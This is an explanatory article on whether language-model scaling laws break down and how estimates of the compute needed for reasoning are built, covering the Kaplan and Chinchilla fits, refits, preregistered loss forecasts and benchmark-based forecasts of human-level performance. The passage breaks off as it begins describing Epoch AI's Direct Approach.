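# Whether AI scaling laws break down at large scale, and what estimates of the scale needed for complex reasoning rest on

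## What scaling laws say and what it takes to extrapolate them to reasoning

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a language model's prediction error to its size, the amount of text it learned from, and the computing power used to train it. Developers use these curves to plan expensive training runs from cheap ones. Since 2020, several published works have also extended these or similar curves far past the measured range to estimate how large a model would have to be to reason well. Some of the estimates are enormous, including one of 10^35 parameters.

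A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is the unit of text the model works with, about three quarters of an English word. The network's adjustable numbers are its parameters, and their count, N, is the usual measure of its size. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, adjusts the parameters so that the model better predicts a very large body of text. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to an estimate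 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development.

Loss measures a model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. It is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 4 corresponds to a typical probability of just under 2 percent for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14 percent. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test problems that a model answers correctly. Scaling laws in the strict sense concern loss, while claims about reasoning nearly always concern benchmark scores, and most of the difficulty lies in inferring one from the other.

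### The power law, with and without a floor

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. As long as neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss followed a power law:

L = A/N^a

Here A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent a sets how fast loss falls as the model grows. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^−a. Loss also followed power laws in data and compute, with different exponents. All the exponents were small. For example, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent.

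A curve of this shape heads for zero, and real loss cannot. Text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect predictor would often be unsure of the next word. Kaplan and colleagues knew this and wrote that their trends must level off eventually because "natural language has non-zero entropy". They saw no levelling in their own data, though, and left it out of the formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put it in. They fitted the losses of more than 400 models with an expression of three terms, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and for finite training. With unlimited data the last term vanishes:

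L = E + A/N^a

The reducible loss, L − E, now falls by a fixed percentage per tenfold step, while the total loss falls by a smaller percentage each time. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one curve has no floor and loses 20 percent per step, and that another has a floor of 2 and loses 40 percent of its reducible part per step.

| Tenfold increases in N | Loss, no floor | Loss, floor of 2 | Reducible part of the loss with a floor |
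|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 2.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 2.43 | 0.43 |

Measurements of only the two smallest models could not distinguish these curves. The curves differ noticeably after three steps, and after ten the loss is 0.43 on the curve without a floor and 2.01 on the curve with one. Total loss on the curve with a floor falls by 20 percent, then 15, then 11. These shrinking improvements follow the scaling law exactly, even though they look like the law is breaking down.

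Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, add that the power law also fails with very little data, where a model does no better than a best guess. The law describes only the range between that plateau and the floor. They also show that a forecast becomes more uncertain the further it extends from the measured runs, even if the floor is known. In practice the floor has to be estimated, which widens the uncertainty further.

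### Three links between resources and reasoning

Drawing a conclusion about reasoning from a parameter count requires inferring loss from resources, a benchmark score from loss, and general reasoning ability from that score.

The link from resources to loss has by far the best evidence. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes laws for overall loss as consistent across many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but adds that researchers still have no agreed explanation of why the laws hold. Without a theory that predicts where a curve should end, anyone extrapolating it has to rely mostly on the measured range.

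The link between loss and benchmark scores is less reliable. Kaplan and colleagues left it open whether better loss would mean better performance on useful tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Some of this irregularity comes from the experiment rather than the task. Scores on a test of common-sense questions were erratic for one group's models but followed a smooth curve for another's, and scores on a reading test showed no trend only where the models covered too narrow a range of losses. *Small-Scale Experiments: Are We There Yet?*, a 2026 review, cites more encouraging work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues,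 in which loss tracked capability across changes in scale, design and tokenizer, provided that the pretraining data stayed the same. That condition is hard to meet in forecasts over many years, since developers change their data all the time.

Many published estimates predict benchmark scores directly from model size, without first predicting loss. If such a forecast is wrong, nobody can tell whether the error came from the loss or from its relation to the score.

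The last step, from a test score to reasoning in general, gets the least attention. Most scaling work on reasoning uses mathematical word problems. Anwar and colleagues point out that these may not reflect broader reasoning ability, and that developers give special attention to training models on mathematics, which can distort any law fitted to the scores. Test problems can also leak into the training data. Either can raise a score with little change in reasoning elsewhere. A score can also understate what a model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. An estimate of how many parameters reasoning requires therefore holds only for a particular way of training and prompting the model, and this condition is rarely stated.

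### What "break down" can mean

People who say that scaling laws are breaking down may have any of three quite different things in mind.

The loss may deviate from its fitted curve. Evidence for this would be a large model whose loss is clearly higher than predicted from smaller models trained on the same kind of data with the same method. The curve must have a floor, because a pure power law is bound to fail somewhere. The comparison must also allow for changes of method, because a new training procedure or dataset can shift both the floor and the slope, as Zhao and Ren note, and the shift can be an improvement.

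Alternatively, the loss may keep falling as predicted while benchmark scores do not improve with it, which loss measurements alone would not reveal. The model is then still getting better at predicting text, but in ways that the benchmark does not test or that are not enough to produce correct answers.

Both relations may also hold while data, money or electrical power run out. Such a shortage would limit what gets built without showing whether a larger model would reason better. The computation for a frontier training run already costs about $500 million, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. The same report describes 125-fold growth in training compute by 2030 as possible without hitting hard limits on energy, chips or data. That is about two orders of magnitude, which is a short distance on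 the logarithmic axis of a scaling law.

### How an estimate comes out, and why small slopes make it explode

Most estimates of the scale needed for reasoning use log-linear extrapolation, which assumes that a score rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in scale. The arithmetic is one division:

tenfold increases needed = points still missing / points gained per tenfold increase

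Take an invented model with 10^11 parameters that scores 30 percent, and a target of 70 percent. Forty points are missing.

| Points gained per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases needed | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10^13 |
| 10 | 4 | 10^15 |
| 5 | 8 | 10^19 |
| 2 | 20 | 10^31 |
| 1 | 40 | 10^51 |

The calculation divides by the slope and then uses the result as an exponent, so when the slope is small, even a small error in it changes the answer greatly. If the true slope is 9 points rather than 10, the answer grows by a factor of about 3, but the same 10 percent error on a slope of 2, making it 1.8, multiplies the answer by roughly 170. Slopes that small are also hard to measure. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 10 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a 2-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance.

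The straight line is a further assumption, and a doubtful one, because a score cannot go below 0 or above 100. As scale grows, many scores follow something like an S-curve, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Suppose a score rises from 2 to 5, 12, 27 and 50 percent over successive tenfold increases in scale. A line through the first two points rises 3 points per step, so it reaches 50 percent after 15 more steps, while the actual score gets there in 3. A forecaster who can measure only weak models fits the line to the flat start of the curve and so greatly overestimates the scale needed, in this example by a factor of a trillion.

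An S-curve is not always a safer choice than a straight line. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two on scores from reasoning training, a later stage of training that rewards correct answers reached through long written reasoning. Both fitted the measured range well, but their predictions diverged beyond it, and which was more accurate varied by run and benchmark. An S-curve can also level off well below 100, in which case the straight line gives the more optimistic forecast. The line's slope also depended on the training material. On AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics contest, the slope was 9.52 points per unit of log compute in the run that included both mathematics and code, compared with 5.66 in the comparison run.

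Anwar and colleagues mention that two studies that fitted flexible curves to individual tasks tested them only up to twice the scale used for fitting. They also cite a proposal from the wider scientific literature that a power law should count as useful only if it extrapolates over at least two orders of magnitude. An estimate that requires extrapolating over 20 orders of magnitude goes far beyond both ranges.

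### From orders of magnitude to years

Converting orders of magnitude of compute into years requires a growth rate. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, one order of magnitude takes 1/log10(g) years. At fourfold annual growth, one order takes about 1.7 years and ten take about 17.

An estimate of fourfold growth a year is now slightly conservative. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended a range of four to five times a year, with 4.2 for the largest models since 2018. Its latest figure, from *Trends in AI* (updated November 5, 2026), is fivefold growth a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. At fivefold growth, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years.

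There are two reasons to keep using the slower rate for projections. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach their maximum useful length of about nine months around 2027. The leading laboratories have also been increasing their share of the world's AI computing power, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI observed in May 2026 that once this stops, the laboratories' growth will depend more directly on total production of AI chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes 2.5 years.

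Turning one of these estimates into a date requires a correction if the estimate counts parameters, as many do, because the conversion works for orders of magnitude of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the tokens and a hundred times the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, each order of magnitude in parameters therefore takes about 3.3 years, compared with 1.7 for an order of magnitude in compute. The invented model that needed four more orders of magnitude in parameters would arrive in about 13 years, and the one that needed 20 in about 66.

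The other correction is for better training methods, which shorten the wait by reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that they reduce it by a factor of two to six a year. Even at the bottom of that range, fourfold annual growth in compute would have the effect of eightfold growth, and an order of magnitude of effective compute would take 1.1 years. The estimate is uncertain, and the report's experts disagree about how long such gains can last, so 1.7 years per order of magnitude is best read as the pace of physical computing power alone.

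## The loss curves: the predicted breaking point of 2020 and tests up to 2026

In the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, fitted one power law for each resource that can limit a model's performance. They also calculated a point at which the laws had to fail.

| Limiting resource | Fitted law for the loss | Fall in loss per tenfold increase | Range measured |
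|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16% | six orders of magnitude |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20% | over two |
| Compute, C, in petaflop-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 11% | eight |

A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations a second. The data law had the narrowest support, because the team's whole collection came to about 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages linked on Reddit. The compute law applies when a compute budget is divided in the best way between a larger model and more text. In these fits, the best use of ten times the budget was a model about five times larger, trained on only about twice as much text.

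### The crossing point

This lopsided division leads to a contradiction. According to Kaplan and colleagues, a compute-efficient run uses about 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 tokens. Putting that number into the data law gives the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach on so little text. The limit falls by 5 to 6 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, while the compute law falls by 11 percent, so the compute law must eventually drop below it. The constants printed in the paper give these values, in nats per token (the unit of loss under the natural logarithm):

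| Petaflop-days | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss under the data law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| 100,000 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.41 |

The two laws cannot both be right in the last row of the table. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing near 10^4 petaflop-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7, and warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The rounded constants in the table put it at 10^5 petaflop-days, which shows how sensitive the crossing is to small changes in the exponents. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their laws would break down at or before this point. They also conjectured that a model at the crossing would have extracted all the reliable information in natural-language text, in which case 1.7 would roughly estimate the irreducible loss.

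The crossing lies at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or twice that at the batch size the paper recommends. Developers soon reached that scale. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. MT-NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, took 8.6 × 10^23, almost exactly the predicted figure. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is hundreds of times larger.

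Developers seldom publish the loss of their largest models, but there is some evidence from just past the predicted breaking point. In Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), an AI company's account of its own models, loss on unseen mathematical reasoning falls from 0.890 bits per byte at 10^21 FLOP to 0.770, 0.647 and finally 0.587 at 10^24. (Bits per byte measures loss per unit of raw text, so models with different tokenizers can be compared.) The last drop is the smallest, as expected if the curve has a floor, but the loss was still falling.

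None of this refutes the 2020 argument, which applied only if developers kept spending most of their extra compute on larger models. From 2022, they had good reason to stop.

### How Chinchilla changed the law

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used three methods to estimate how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. First, they took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute across many training runs. Second, they trained models of various sizes at nine fixed budgets and found the size that gave the lowest loss at each budget. Third, they fitted the formula with a floor from the previous section. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73. An exponent of 0.5 means that parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion.

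The fitted formula was:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The loss formula determines the best way to divide a fixed compute budget C between model size N and amount of text D. Compute is proportional to N × D, so a model that is 1 percent larger gets about 1 percent less text. The best division is where the benefit of a slightly larger model equals the harm from having less text, which happens when 0.34 × 406.4/N^0.34 equals 0.28 × 410.7/D^0.28. Solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C^(0.28/0.62), or roughly C^0.45.

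The formula also shows that Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, had too little training data for its size. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, and its penalty for limited training is 0.251 nats, almost five times its penalty for finite size, 0.052. For the same compute, a model with 70 billion parameters could train on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size penalty would rise to 0.084, but the training penalty would fall to 0.163, reducing total loss from 1.993 to 1.937. Hoffmann and colleagues built that model and named it Chinchilla. It had lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts, and it scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions on academic subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0.

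This formula removes the contradiction of 2020 because every prediction includes the penalty for limited text, so the predicted loss can never fall below what the text allows. With the best division of compute between model size and text, the reducible loss falls by about 30 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, and the total loss levels off towards 1.69. That is close to the 1.7 conjectured in 2020, but the similarity means little because both numbers depend on the texts and tokenizers, and the two teams used different ones.

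Several explanations for the 2020 error have some support. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and normally shrinks towards the end of a run. The 2020 team had trained its models on one long schedule, of about 130 billion tokens, and treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. But the learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is higher than it would be in a short run with its own schedule. This distortion favoured smaller models trained for longer at small compute budgets and faded at large ones, so the best model size seemed to grow with compute faster than it really did.

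Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter count, which left out the embedding parameters (the table that turns each token into numbers). These make up little of a large model but can be a substantial share of a small one, and many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study at that small scale and counted parameters the same way, they got an exponent close to the 2020 one.

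The correction is a problem for estimates that state the requirements for reasoning as a number of parameters. Most of the largest models of 2020 and 2021 were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size, so a trend line through them shows the effect of adding parameters without adding text. Chinchilla, which was trained on more text, beat a model four times its size. Size has since become an even weaker guide to ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the rule of thumb derived from Chinchilla as 20 tokens per parameter, and notes that developers now often go far beyond it to get a small model that is cheap to run.

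### Re-fitting Chinchilla

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the Chinchilla paper's plots and refitted the formula. The published constants fit the reconstructed data poorly and disagreed with the original paper's other two methods. The published uncertainty was also implausibly small. For the exponent of 0.46, the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles was 0.001 wide. A range that narrow would have required more than 600,000 experiments, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500. One cause of these problems was that their fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the corrected fit describes the data better and agrees with the other two methods, which strengthened the case for growing model size and training data equally, although it discredited the exact constants.

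Small differences within the measured range become large outside it. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the first of the Chinchilla methods gives an optimal run of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP on 216 trillion tokens. The formula, whose exponent is 0.04 lower, gives 8.6 × 10^28 FLOP on about 1,430 trillion tokens. Both estimates come from the same laboratory and largely the same training runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues also found a slight bend in their own data, which a fit to small models would miss. They fitted separate straight lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the points on the frontier between compute and loss, and the slopes differed. They left the bend out of their law but said it might mean that even smaller models would be best at very large compute budgets.

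### Forecasts registered in advance

Publishing a forecast before a run starts is a much harder test of a scaling law than fitting a curve to finished runs. Marin, an open project that develops language models, carried out this test with its Delphi models of May 2026. The team wrote a recipe that sets a model's design and training settings for any compute budget, trained a set of small models with it, and registered a prediction of the loss for a run of 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. The resulting model has 25 billion parameters and trained on about 600 billion tokens. Its final loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast.

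*Meta Models* (2026) used the same data to compare forecasting methods. The methods used 81 runs of between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP to predict seven larger ones. The Delphi team's forecasts missed by 0.018 nats on average. The ordinary Chinchilla formula, fitted to the same 81 runs, missed by 0.149, about eight times as much. A machine-learning model that learned to correct the formula's errors reduced the average error to 0.009, although it missed the largest run by 0.032. The data and the training recipe were identical throughout, so a poor forecast may result from the fitting method and does not by itself show that a scaling law has failed.

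Percy Liang described another of the project's preregistered forecasts in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026). The model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, here 16 billion of 129 billion. The team predicted a loss of 2.252. The run finished with a lower loss, which is better for the model but still an error in the forecast.

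The Delphi team also tried to predict scores on MMLU, HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics word problems). Models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOP score near chance on these tests, so their scores offer almost nothing to extrapolate. The team instead extrapolated the probability that a model gives to correct answers, which improves smoothly even while the score stays near chance. It then converted that probability into a score using an S-curve fitted to models from outside the project.

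*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested this two-step method on the Delphi models, assuming access to reference models that already scored higher than the target. The S-curve fitted well. The step from compute to loss should have been easier, but it became inaccurate when enough of the larger models were held out of the fit, which made the score forecasts inaccurate too.

The need for reference models is a more basic limitation. The S-curve for a 25-billion-parameter model is known because other developers have already trained better ones. Anyone estimating the scale needed for reasoning beyond that of any existing model has no better models to show where the curve steepens or flattens.

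### The shape of the formula

Because the Chinchilla formula simply adds its two penalties, it implies that a given increase in text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, tested that assumption on two sets of training runs and found it wrong. Increasing size and text together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They proposed a formula with one more constant, k:

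L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. With any other value, the effect of more text depends on the model's size, as in Kaplan and colleagues' formula for size and data together. The researchers fitted both versions to the smaller runs and compared their average percentage errors on runs held out of the fit. One set of runs came from Farseer, an earlier study, and the other was Meta's own.

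| Runs to predict | Chinchilla, Farseer runs | Skaling, Farseer runs | Chinchilla, Meta runs | Skaling, Meta runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More text | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Well beyond the range in both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The new formula does better than the Chinchilla formula nearly everywhere, but its advantage in the hardest test is uneven. The two are practically tied on the Farseer runs, and the large improvement on Meta's own runs comes from only three models. The Chinchilla formula did worst on models that were very large or very small for the amount of text they were trained on, and the second group includes today's heavily trained small models. The choice of formula also affects planning, because at the scale of the largest current runs, the two formulas' values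 for the best number of tokens per parameter differ by a factor of about 100.

Loss changes so slowly with compute that an error of a few percent in predicted loss means a large error in the compute needed to reach a target. By the original Chinchilla constants, the reducible loss at Chinchilla's budget is about 0.25 out of a total of 1.94. Starting there, a 0.2 percent error in the total, like Delphi's, is equivalent to misjudging the required compute by about 10 percent. An error of 2 percent is equivalent to a factor of three, and an error of 5 percent to a factor of about 25. Predicting the loss from a known budget is therefore much more reliable than predicting the budget needed for a target loss. Estimates of the scale needed for reasoning always require the latter prediction.

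### Forecasts that missed

*Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) gives a clear example of fitted loss curves failing at larger scale. Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared a plain training recipe with one that changed the network's activation function, strengthened a setting that shrinks the parameters during training, and rescaled the gradients, which the training program uses to adjust the parameters. For each recipe, he fitted a power law with a floor to five runs of up to 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The modified recipe's loss departed from its curve at around 3 × 10^20 FLOP, less than ten times the largest compute used in the fit. The plain recipe's loss departed from its curve at around 10^21 FLOP, less than thirty times that compute.

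The modified recipe was better in small models and worse in large ones. Extrapolation predicted that the plain recipe would overtake it at 4 to 5 × 10^21 FLOP, but it did so at 2 to 3 × 10^20, less than a tenth of the predicted compute. Xiao contrasts these results with GPT-4, for which OpenAI reported accurate forecasts across increases in compute of up to 10,000 times, and says the techniques and conditions behind that success remain unclear.

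Another of Xiao's experiments shows that a fault in training can easily be mistaken for a breakdown of the scaling law. He trained increasingly wide models with the same learning rate, and loss fell smoothly up to about 10^20 FLOP, then jumped above the trend. The wider models had become unstable early in training. Either of two known remedies restored a smooth curve, normalising part of the network's internal calculation or lowering the learning rate in proportion to the model's width. Using both worked better still in the largest models, so normalisation alone had hidden a remaining problem.

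Bad training settings can also distort the small end of a curve. *Small-Scale Experiments*, a paper from Meta and New York University, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations of training settings tried at each size, no usable law appeared. With 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. If a team tunes all its models equally little, the small ones will tend to look worse than they should, which makes the fitted curve too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic.

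Extrapolations can also be too pessimistic. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) fitted a law with a floor to the error rate of an image-recognition model trained on up to 500 million examples. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fit the data almost equally well, because a change in the floor can make up for a change in the slope. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 came closest to the results for one to two billion examples. Ten times as many examples remove 42 percent of the reducible error with an exponent of 0.24, and 60 percent with 0.40.

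The usual error bars show little of this because they are calculated on the assumption that the formula is correct and the scatter around it meets standard statistical conditions. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Conformalized Scaling Laws* shows in a simulation that such intervals are too narrow when a forecast is for more compute than the fitted runs used.

### Repeated text

Loss laws usually assume that a model sees each piece of text once. High-quality text is scarce, so developers often repeat the best of it many times. In the ByteDance-led study *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how this repetition affects forecasts. They sorted a large collection of web text by quality and drew most of their training text from the top 5 percent, which they repeated about 16 times in their most selective mixture. They then fitted an ordinary loss law to models with between 252 million and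 1.2 billion parameters. It described those models well but predicted too low a loss for larger ones.

In a comparison of two 850-million-parameter models, one saw the best text about 16 times and the other about 10 times. Their losses were similar early in training, but the model with more repetition improved more slowly later and finished with a higher loss. A forecaster who stopped both runs early would have missed the difference.

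The researchers corrected the law by replacing compute with an estimate of how much information a model has absorbed. In this estimate, better text counts for more, and each repetition of the same text adds less than the one before, at a rate that depends on the model's size. The corrected law, fitted to 27 small runs, predicted the loss of models of up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15 percent and a maximum of 0.96 percent. They measured loss as an average over five question-answering benchmarks, so the result does not apply directly to ordinary pretraining loss. It does suggest that repetition bends the loss curve predictably, and that a law fitted without repetition will underestimate the loss of runs that rely on it.

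### What has to stay fixed

A loss law extrapolates when the large run is the same experiment as the small ones with more compute. The mixture of training text, the tokenizer, the text used to measure the loss and the basic design of the network all have to stay the same. The degree of repetition in the training text also has to stay the same, unless the formula accounts for it. The number of tokens per parameter should stay close to the values in the fitted runs, since the Chinchilla formula is inaccurate at extreme ratios. Settings such as the learning rate have to change as models grow, but the rule for changing them must stay fixed and work at every size. Delphi's recipe included such a rule, while Xiao's fixed learning rate worked only in the narrower models.

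Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their study on a different web collection and on computer code. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50 on the web collection and 0.53 on the code, both close to the original figure. The advice to increase parameters and tokens together therefore seems fairly general. The floor and slope of the loss curve depend more on the text, as Zhao and Ren warned.

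A change in training text and methods can matter as much as years of growth in compute. Magic compared its models with four open ones from other developers and calculated that its recipe needed between 15 and 127 times less compute to reach the same loss on unseen mathematical reasoning. A curve fitted to any of those four models would have overestimated the compute Magic's recipe needed by one or two orders of magnitude, because it would have described only that model's own recipe.

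## Forecasts of the scale needed for human-level performance

Forecasting a date for human-level performance from a loss curve requires first deciding how low the loss has to be. In 2020 Lukas Finnveden tried to determine that level from benchmark scores. In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI looked instead for the loss at which an expert could no longer tell a model's text from a person's.

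### Extending GPT-3's benchmark scores

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper reported benchmark scores for eight models, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used those scores to estimate how much larger such models would have to be to do about as well as the tests allow.

He first put all the tests on one scale, with random guessing at 0 and the best achievable score at 100. A model that gets 55 percent on a four-choice test scores 40 on this scale, because it has covered 30 of the 75 points between chance and a perfect score. The best achievable scores were partly guesswork. Where a human score existed, he set the maximum about 5 points above it, and for translation he chose a figure somewhat arbitrarily. He then averaged the results within 11 categories of task and weighted the categories equally, so that the ten arithmetic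 tests, whose scores rose suddenly and late, would not distort the overall average.

He then plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss, which reflects both the model's size and the amount of training text. All eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which favoured the small ones, so a simpler plot against size would have produced too shallow a line. Using loss assumes that two models with equal loss do equally well on the tests, however they reached that loss.

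Most categories rose along fairly straight lines, and Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves. The data points were too few and too noisy for him to tell where an S-curve would bend, so he fixed its midpoint at 50. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above about 90, and the S-curves to be slightly too pessimistic, though he called this speculation.

The last step was to convert loss into compute. Kaplan and colleagues' laws contradict each other beyond about a trillion parameters, and Finnveden chose the one that requires more text and therefore more compute. Under that law, 10,000 times the compute is enough to train a model only about 200 times larger.

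He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, costing around $1 billion in 2020. He thought it more likely than not that five or six orders of magnitude would be enough, at $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software might save one order of magnitude, even allowing for a shortage of data, and cheaper hardware might save another. A second set of constants from the same paper by Kaplan and colleagues raised the compute estimates by a factor of two to five.

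Finnveden expected a model with near-perfect scores on the benchmarks to automate many short tasks, such as customer service and routine research assistance, but to remain "a lot worse than humans at a lot of important tasks". He did not call this human-level intelligence, and none of the benchmarks tested long-term planning or the ability to come up with new scientific ideas.

*Predictions for GPT-N* (2020), a forum post, used the same eight models but plotted scores directly against model size. Its author sorted 63 benchmarks, mostly by eye, by the shape of the trend. Scores on some rose in a straight line, including TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) and SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tests), and for these the author calculated the size at which the line would reach 100 percent. Arithmetic scores rose faster than a straight line. About half of the skills seemed to be levelling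 off, including HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short description. The author concluded that larger models would not improve much on that half.

This method has the flaw that Finnveden avoided, since the large models were trained on too little text, which makes the curves flatten early. A commenter also pointed out that several of the "levelling" scores were already close to human performance or to 100 percent, and a score with a maximum has to level off somewhere. HellaSwag scores still had plenty of room to rise, from 79 percent for GPT-3 to 95 percent for GPT-4 three years later. A later forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, uses the same benchmark to show that better training recipes have reduced the compute needed by a factor of more than ten across families of models.

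### How Finnveden's forecast fared

Google's PaLM, trained in 2022 with 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens, provided the first check. In Finnveden's follow-up, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, the model's average score falls on the S-curve fitted to GPT-3 alone. PaLM scored above the curve for SuperGLUE and below the curves for general-knowledge questions and sentence completion. Finnveden was cautious about the match because the average depended on his arbitrary weights. PaLM also benefited from two years of improvements in methods, so a result exactly on trend was arguably slightly disappointing. GPT-4's average was also on trend, though OpenAI had reported results for only four of the relevant benchmarks.

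The Chinchilla results then changed the conversion from loss to compute. Finnveden explained in the discussion below his follow-up that they brought his own forecast closer, because a given loss now needed less compute. They had the opposite effect on forecasts that start from the brain. The best known of these, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, uses the amount of computation in a human brain to estimate how many parameters a model would need, and then estimates how much training a model of that size requires. After Chinchilla, a model of fixed size needed far more text. When Finnveden put the new ratio of text to parameters into his copy of Cotra's calculation, the median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

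Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3. That increase is just past Finnveden's minimum of three orders of magnitude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates a two- to sixfold yearly gain from better training methods, which would add another 1.5 to 3.9 orders over the five years between the models, for a total of about 5 to 7 in effective compute. The forecast of five or six therefore looks reasonable for the tests it covered. However, those tests stopped being informative early, and by 2022 Finnveden already considered some of them almost solved and recommended harder ones.

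### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's method does not require a benchmark. In 2021, Barnett had tried to define human-level performance as a loss equal to the entropy of text, which is its inherent unpredictability. But if the scaling curve has that entropy as its floor, no finite model can reach it. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how close to the floor a model must get to count as human-level. They called their method the Direct Approach because it works from the scaling law, without Cotra's comparison to the brain.

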